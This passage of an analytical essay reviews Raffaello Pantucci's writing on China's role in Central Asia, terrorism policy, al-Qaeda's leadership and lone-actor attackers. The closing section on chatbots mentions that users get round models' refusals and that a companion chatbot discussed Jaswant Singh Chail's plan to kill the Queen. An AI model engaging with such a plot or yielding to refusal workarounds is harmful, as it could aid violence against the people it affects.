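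He advised Congress not to see everything there as a contest with China. He also suggested that the US give more support to Central Asian border forces and release blocked funds that could help ordinary Afghans. His most debatable proposal was to put the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, back on the US terrorism list, from which the Trump administration had removed it in 2020. Pantucci argued that some Uyghur groups do have jihadist ties. Tanrikut considers the strength of Uyghur militants in Afghanistan, and especially their network inside Xinjiang, unclear and contested.

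Pantucci said in the testimony that Beijing was unlikely to be the first to recognise the Taliban government, and Russia became the first to do so in July 2025.

Afghanistan is the best evidence for the thesis, because China has largely stayed out even though the country is eager for investment, and an empire-builder would normally welcome such a neighbour. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a patient empire-builder might also stay out of a poor country under sanctions.

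Pantucci's argument that China gained influence inadvertently applies to its rise in Central Asia, not to Chinese foreign policy in general. On Ukraine, he describes a government that weighed its interests and chose. In a March 2022 article for RUSI, he compared China's responses to three Russian interventions. In 2008 Beijing expressed "concern" over Georgia and worked to keep the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body, from backing Moscow. In 2014 it neither praised nor condemned the seizure of Crimea. In 2022 it blamed the United States over Ukraine. He concluded that China's relations with Washington had changed far more than its relations with Moscow, and that China would put Russia ahead of Ukraine even though China had become Ukraine's largest trading partner in 2019.

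Pantucci's thesis may also apply to only one period. Farry noted in 2022 that trade with Central Asia had yet to reach the scale Beijing expected. That January, Xi had proposed raising it to $70 billion by 2030. By Chinese figures, it passed that level within the year and exceeded $100 billion in 2025, partly because sanctions diverted Russia-bound goods through Central Asia. Beijing did not plan that diversion, so the growth in trade fits Pantucci's account rather well. The diplomacy fits it less well. In June 2025 Xi and the five Central Asian presidents met in Astana and signed a treaty of permanent good-neighbourliness, and work has begun on a railway from China through Kyrgyzstan to Uzbekistan. The treaty is not a defence pact, so China is still avoiding a commitment to defend the region. But its leaders now recognise their position in Central Asia and are deliberately building on it.

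### Who attacks Chinese targets

China's influence has made Chinese people abroad a target. The South China Morning Post reported that witnesses at the 2022 hearing said hostility to China among the region's extremists and separatists had grown since the American withdrawal. A few weeks before the hearing, separatists from Balochistan, a province in south-west Pakistan, had killed the director of the Confucius Institute at Karachi University, two Chinese staff and their driver.

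In *China's International Terrorist Problem* (2023), a commentary for RSIS, Pantucci found that jihadists often threatened China but rarely attacked it, despite its treatment of Muslims in Xinjiang. The main Uyghur militant group had not struck a Chinese target in a very long time. Islamic State's Afghan branch produced anti-Chinese propaganda but had carried out only one prominent attack, on a Kabul hotel in December 2022. Baloch or Sindhi separatists, who see China as the partner of a government they are fighting, carried out most attacks on Chinese nationals in Pakistan. Pantucci expected more such "angry locals" as Belt and Road grew.

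Pantucci was careful about the evidence. A group that carries out few attacks may be weak, patient or under police pressure, and counting attacks doesn't show which. His categories also overlap more than his conclusion suggests. He traced the 2021 bombing that killed nine Chinese engineers at Dasu to people linked to the Pakistani Taliban, a jihadist group, but noted that the group also has separatist aims.

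The forecast was right about Pakistan. Defense One (2025) describes a series of deadly attacks in 2024 by the Balochistan Liberation Army on Chinese workers and Belt and Road projects, including one near Karachi airport that killed two Chinese nationals. The forecast may not hold for Central Asia. RUSI's *Terrorist Organisations and Conservative Islamic Influencers are Capitalising on Sinophobia*, from November 2025, presents China's repression of Muslims as a focus for criticism there, which gives jihadists more to exploit than the 2023 commentary implied. Later that month, according to Tajikistan's government, attackers operating from Afghanistan killed five Chinese nationals on the Tajik side of the border. China had built its base in Tajikistan to watch for this kind of spillover.

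## Commentary on terrorism, lone actors and AI chatbots

Pantucci also writes a lot of journalism. RSIS lists about sixty articles from February 2020 to January 2023, but the list must have gaps, because it has 41 for 2022 and only four for 2021. Roughly half are about China and Central Asia. He wrote about terrorism for the Financial Times, which ran six of his articles in that period, and for The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language newspaper. Other articles appeared in Foreign Policy, The Times, The Telegraph and Lawfare, an American website on national security law. The list also includes *Terrorism and the Mind*, a March 2022 piece for the BBC.

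Journalists also call him after attacks. After a gunman murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Pantucci wrote an article for The Observer, spoke to the Financial Times and gave the BBC World Service a long interview. He reposts much of this work on his website, sometimes with frank notes. He warned readers there that his 2021 testimony to the US Congress had no footnotes and "probably needed a bit of tidying".

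### Definitions, sentences and budgets

Three of Pantucci's arguments come up repeatedly. One appeared in the Financial Times in June 2020 under the headline "Drifting definitions of terrorism endanger us all". His testimony to two House subcommittees in September 2021 helps to explain this concern. He described attackers whose beliefs the Home Office classes as "mixed, unstable or unclear", and who often also have a history of mental illness. He doubted that they all belonged in the terrorist category, since a terrorist should at least have a clear political motive. But the public will at first treat such a person as a terrorist, which leads to tension between communities.

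In November 2021, a man's home-made bomb exploded in a taxi outside a Liverpool hospital. In the Times article *It's time to rethink our counterterrorism strategy*, Pantucci wrote that people had assumed an Islamist motive from the bomber's ethnicity and religious history, although investigators had found no clear evidence of one.

He also objects when governments apply the label unevenly. In March 2022, after the foreign secretary seemed to encourage Britons to fight for Ukraine, Pantucci pointed out in The Times that Britain had jailed people for fighting in Syria. Some of them had joined Kurdish forces that the government was supporting against Islamic State. He feared Muslims would conclude that the rules depended on race. The law was more consistent than the rhetoric because, as he noted, the offence was joining a banned organisation, not fighting, but far more people hear a minister's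 remark than read a statute.

A strict definition has drawbacks too. The police can't establish a motive during a stabbing attack, and Pantucci accepted that the distinction means little to the victims. His concern is more justified for what happens afterwards, in court, in the statistics and in public debate. For example, Britain's arrest figures jumped after the ban on Palestine Action.

Foreign Policy published "Tougher Sentencing Won't Stop Terrorism" on 10 February 2020, eight days after a man recently released from prison stabbed two people in Streatham, south London. Some of the cases Pantucci had described in The Observer in 2018 support the headline, because they show that prison can make some people more dangerous, and most of those people are eventually released. One of the two men who murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013 had left a young offender institution, where he was serving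 time for drug offences, with a more hardline Islamist outlook. A week after the murder, radicalised inmates at a Yorkshire prison took a guard hostage.

Still, the Streatham attacker could not have stabbed anyone in the street that day if he had been in prison. Longer sentences prevent some attacks while they last. The question is how many, and whether spending the same money on supervision and help after release would prevent more.

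Pantucci's third argument is against cutting back counter-terrorism efforts. He made it in the Financial Times in "We Might Be Done with Jihadis but They Are Not Done with Us" (2021) and again in "Downgrade counter-terrorism efforts at your peril" (December 2022). The argument is hard to test because a year with few attacks may mean either that the threat has faded or that the spending is working. People who study terrorism for a living have an interest in the second explanation.

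Recent assessments give Pantucci some support. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and found that the threat was broadly stable from year to year, with jihadism still the main terrorist threat. RUSI's *Learning the Wrong Lessons?* (March 2026) warns that security debates have sidelined violent extremism and that obsolete assumptions are returning. A stable threat is an argument against abolishing existing counterterrorism measures, but it doesn't show that the present level of spending is right.

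### Did al-Qaeda die with its leader?

Less than three weeks before he warned against downgrading counter-terrorism, Pantucci came close to declaring al-Qaeda's leadership finished. An American drone strike in Kabul had killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's leader since Osama bin Laden's death, at the end of July 2022. Four months later, al-Qaeda had neither confirmed his death nor named a successor. In *Did al-Qaeda Die With Ayman al-Zawahiri?*, Pantucci and Kabir Taneja of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, took this silence as a sign of serious weakness (Pantucci and Taneja, 2022).

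They began with how quickly jihadist groups had responded to a leader's death in the past. In 2011, al-Qaeda commented on bin Laden's death within days and confirmed al-Zawahiri as leader the next month. In 2019, Islamic State confirmed its leader's death and announced a replacement within days.

They then considered possible reasons for the delay. The Americans might have killed somebody else, as had happened in earlier drone strikes, but this time they had released unusually specific details. Al-Qaeda might not know whether its leader was alive, which would be strange for a group whose members moved around Afghanistan so easily. The presumed heir, Saif al-Adl, whom most analysts believed to be in Iran, might be unable to reach his colleagues, dead, or lying low because an Israeli operation had killed another senior al-Qaeda figure in Tehran.

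Pantucci and Taneja argued that whichever of these was true, al-Qaeda had lost control of events, especially since it had released an undated recording of al-Zawahiri instead of responding to the reports. They found more evidence in South Asia. Al-Qaeda's branch there was backing the Pakistani Taliban against Pakistan's government while the Afghan Taliban, al-Qaeda's hosts, were trying to mediate between the two. This suggested that the branch had little direction from the top. The affiliates in Africa were strong, but they were fighting local wars.

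The news agency AFP drew heavily on the article. Pantucci wrote on his website that other researchers "took us to task on Twitter", but he didn't name them or repeat their criticism. He still thought the core of al-Qaeda was "a busted flush", though he wondered whether the affiliates might regain strength.

Other analysts had already published more optimistic views of al-Qaeda's prospects. Hoffman, in *What Zawahiri's Killing Means for al-Qaeda*, written just after the strike, credited al-Zawahiri with holding the movement together and leaving a robust network of affiliates in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Mendelsohn and Clarke (2022), in *Zawahiri's Legacy and the Prospects for an al-Qaeda Revival*, thought that the group had stagnated under him but that his successor would have new opportunities. Another analysis, *The Death of Ayman al-Zawahiri*, argued that much depended on whom al-Qaeda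 chose to replace him and how it managed the transition. By that standard, al-Qaeda had started poorly, since four months had passed without it announcing a successor.

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the name "al-Qaeda". Hoffman was describing the affiliates, while Pantucci and Taneja were writing mainly about the core, so both could be right. If the affiliates already made their own tactical decisions, as Hoffman says, they could manage for quite a while without hearing from headquarters.

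The weak step in the Lawfare article is the claim that the silence indicates weakness whatever the reason. Pantucci and Taneja themselves mention that the Taliban concealed the death of their leader, Mullah Omar, for years. The Taliban went on to conquer Afghanistan. A movement can hide a death for sound tactical reasons and still succeed, and a leader who stays quiet in Tehran may still be giving orders. The silence is therefore only moderate evidence of trouble.

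The core has not obviously recovered since. Colombo (2026) describes crises of authority, ideology and cohesion among the main jihadist movements in the Middle East, and attributes them largely to the decline of al-Qaeda's and Islamic State's central leadership. Related groups remain active from the Sahel to Pakistan. Zelin (2026) is more worried, citing United Nations monitors who called the threat "multipolar and complex" and found both organisations adapting how they recruit, raise money and use technology. He sees "a slowly reopening window for strategic surprise", though he does not expect a return to 2001.

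Pantucci and Taneja were probably right about al-Qaeda's core. Whether al-Qaeda as a whole is no longer "the menace that it once was" depends on whether any of its affiliates decides to attack the West. They wrote that the affiliates could do so but had not.

Pantucci's forecasts from the year before have a mixed record. He told Congress in September 2021 that al-Qaeda was unlikely to rebuild the means for large attacks on the West for at least two years, and that Pakistan faced the more immediate danger. Both judgements held up. He and Abdul Basit, an RSIS colleague, also wrote in an article that month that Islamic State had peaked and that its impact was now likely to be local, but in March 2024 its gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside Moscow.

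### Lone actors after Woolwich

Pantucci has worked on lone actors longer than on almost any other subject. His 2011 typology sorted attackers by their ties to other people, which matter because police can detect a message, a meeting or a payment.

In May 2013 two men ran over Lee Rigby in Woolwich, south-east London, killed him with knives, and stayed to explain themselves to passers-by who were filming. In his 2018 essay for The Observer, Pantucci argued that this murder became a model. The killers had shown, on camera, that two men could shock a country with a car and kitchen knives. Roshonara Choudhry had carried out a similar attack three years earlier, when she stabbed her MP, Stephen Timms, and al-Qaeda's English-language magazine had praised her. But Timms survived, and people took a while to understand what had happened.

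Pantucci counted at least 16 Islamist plots or attacks in Britain over the next five years that involved blades. Some were clearly connected to Woolwich. Brusthom Ziamani, the teenager with the knife and the hammer, called one of the killers a "legend", and another plotter shared pictures of the killers with friends. Woolwich also influenced a white supremacist, who attacked a South Asian man in a Welsh supermarket in 2015 and shouted that it was revenge for Rigby.

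These individual cases are more persuasive than the total, because Pantucci gives no matching count for the years before 2013. Many of the 16 might also have happened without Woolwich, since an Islamic State spokesman told followers in 2014 to kill Westerners with rocks, knives or cars. Pantucci admitted that the spread of terrorist methods is hard to trace.

The word "lone" is also hard to apply to Rigby's killers. As a pair, they would have to be a "lone wolf pack" in Pantucci's 2011 typology. But both had spent years around al-Muhajiroun, a British extremist network, and MI5 had investigated them. One had tried to reach Somalia to join al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate there. Pantucci wrote that nobody knew how far they had discussed the attack with others. Classifying attackers by their contacts depends on how much investigators know about those contacts.

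Pantucci ended the essay hopefully. He thought that simple attacks would gradually lose their power to shock, because a stabbing for the caliphate looks much like any other stabbing, and that a movement made up of such attackers would lose its ideological coherence. He called Woolwich possibly "the beginning of the end", though he thought the end could take decades. Lecerf and colleagues found that jihadism still ranks first in Europe, which does not refute him, but the decline is slow if it is happening.

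A year later he described the British extreme right as moving in the opposite direction, from shambolic loners towards organised networks. His example of the loners was Neil Lewington, whom police arrested in 2008 for urinating on a railway platform and who turned out to be planning a bombing campaign. His example of the networks was National Action, a banned neo-Nazi group of mostly younger men. MI5's more recent emphasis on individuals and small groups suggests that this shift has been limited.

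By 2021 Pantucci was more interested in attackers' personalities than in groups. He and Shashi Jayakumar, another RSIS colleague, discussed a 16-year-old in Singapore who had planned to murder Muslims at two mosques in imitation of the Christchurch attacks. The boy held extreme right-wing ideas, but a fascination with gore seemed to matter at least as much. Pantucci and Jayakumar argued that many such people are looking for significance and adopt whatever ideology is available. They favoured early help from schools, social workers and mentors, but worried about how this would affect teenagers who were merely curious.

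That view is hard to reconcile with Pantucci's three-driver model, which includes ideology as a driver. If some attackers adopt an ideology only for show, the model doesn't explain them. He could reply that people without a real political motive are not terrorists, but that would make the model true by definition.

Lone actors are hard to stop because they use everyday objects, act soon after deciding to, and often give the police no grounds to detain them beforehand. But many tell somebody first, frequently online and sometimes in public. In his testimony, Pantucci urged American and European agencies to work together on spotting these disclosures.

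### Two remarks about ChatGPT

In April 2023 Pantucci made two comments on chatbots in the Daily Mail's *AI chatbots could be 'easily be programmed' to groom young men*, an article about a lawyer's warning. These replies to a reporter are too brief to show his general position on AI risk, but both raise questions that later evidence bears on.

He said that AI like ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, could "enhance" a lone actor. It would be "a perfect foil" for somebody who wanted to make sense of things alone and was afraid to discuss them with other people. He was talking about company and conversation, and did not mention weapons. The idea follows from his earlier account of British jihadism, in which people usually needed contact with other extremists before they acted. A chatbot might supply a kind of contact to someone who has none.

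A case that fits had already occurred on Christmas Day 2021, when police at Windsor Castle arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow. He had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II and had discussed the plan with a chatbot called Sarai, which he regarded as his girlfriend. A court convicted him of treason, not of a terrorism offence. Jonathan Hall, the government's reviewer of terrorism law, highlighted the case in his report published in July 2025.

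Chail confided in a chatbot, much as Pantucci later imagined someone doing. He discussed a plan with it, but this does not show that he got the plan from it or that he would not have acted without it. He was talking to Sarai, a companion chatbot, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, so any danger comes from companion chatbots at least as much as from ChatGPT, the product Pantucci named.

The evidence beyond such cases is limited. Researchers have shown that chatbots can produce extremist material, and Islamic State's Afghan branch has encouraged its supporters to use AI tools. But there is little sign so far that terrorist groups have automated radicalisation, which usually involves friends, relatives and a good deal of chance. People are also hard to persuade, and jihadists in particular want religious rulings from respected scholars.

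This last objection is weaker than it seems. The isolated person Pantucci describes may want a listener more than a scholar, and the volunteers who packed *Islam for Dummies* for their trip to Syria were not very selective about their sources.

Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, thinks AI will probably lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning rather than transform terrorism overnight. He thinks it will probably also give the authorities better tools and create new risks of surveillance. The word "enhance" is modest enough to fit that forecast. There is no good evidence for the stronger claim that chatbots are turning large numbers of harmless people into killers.

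But the absence of cases is only mildly reassuring, because investigators usually don't see a suspect's private conversations until after an arrest, and chatbots have spread and improved very quickly.

If lone actors often give themselves away by talking, as Pantucci suggests, chatbots could also affect whether they are caught. When someone confides in a chatbot instead of a friend who might call the police, the police may lose one of the few warnings they get. But the conversation may leave a record with the company, unlike a remark in a pub. Whether chatbots make lone actors harder or easier to catch may therefore depend on what companies look for and when they report it.

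The Daily Mail asked whether an AI company could be held responsible if a terrorist attacked after a bot had groomed him. Pantucci found it "a bit difficult to blame the company", because he was "not entirely sure they are able to control the machine themselves". Developers' control is indeed limited. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways round the refusals.

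But lack of control is a poor excuse for a company that chose to release the product, just as a firm that sells a car with unreliable brakes doesn't escape blame by saying it can't make them work. A better defence would be that the attacker made his own decision and the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. That defence gets weaker with each known case, and it doesn't help somebody who deliberately builds a chatbot to recruit terrorists, which was the possibility in the newspaper's headline.
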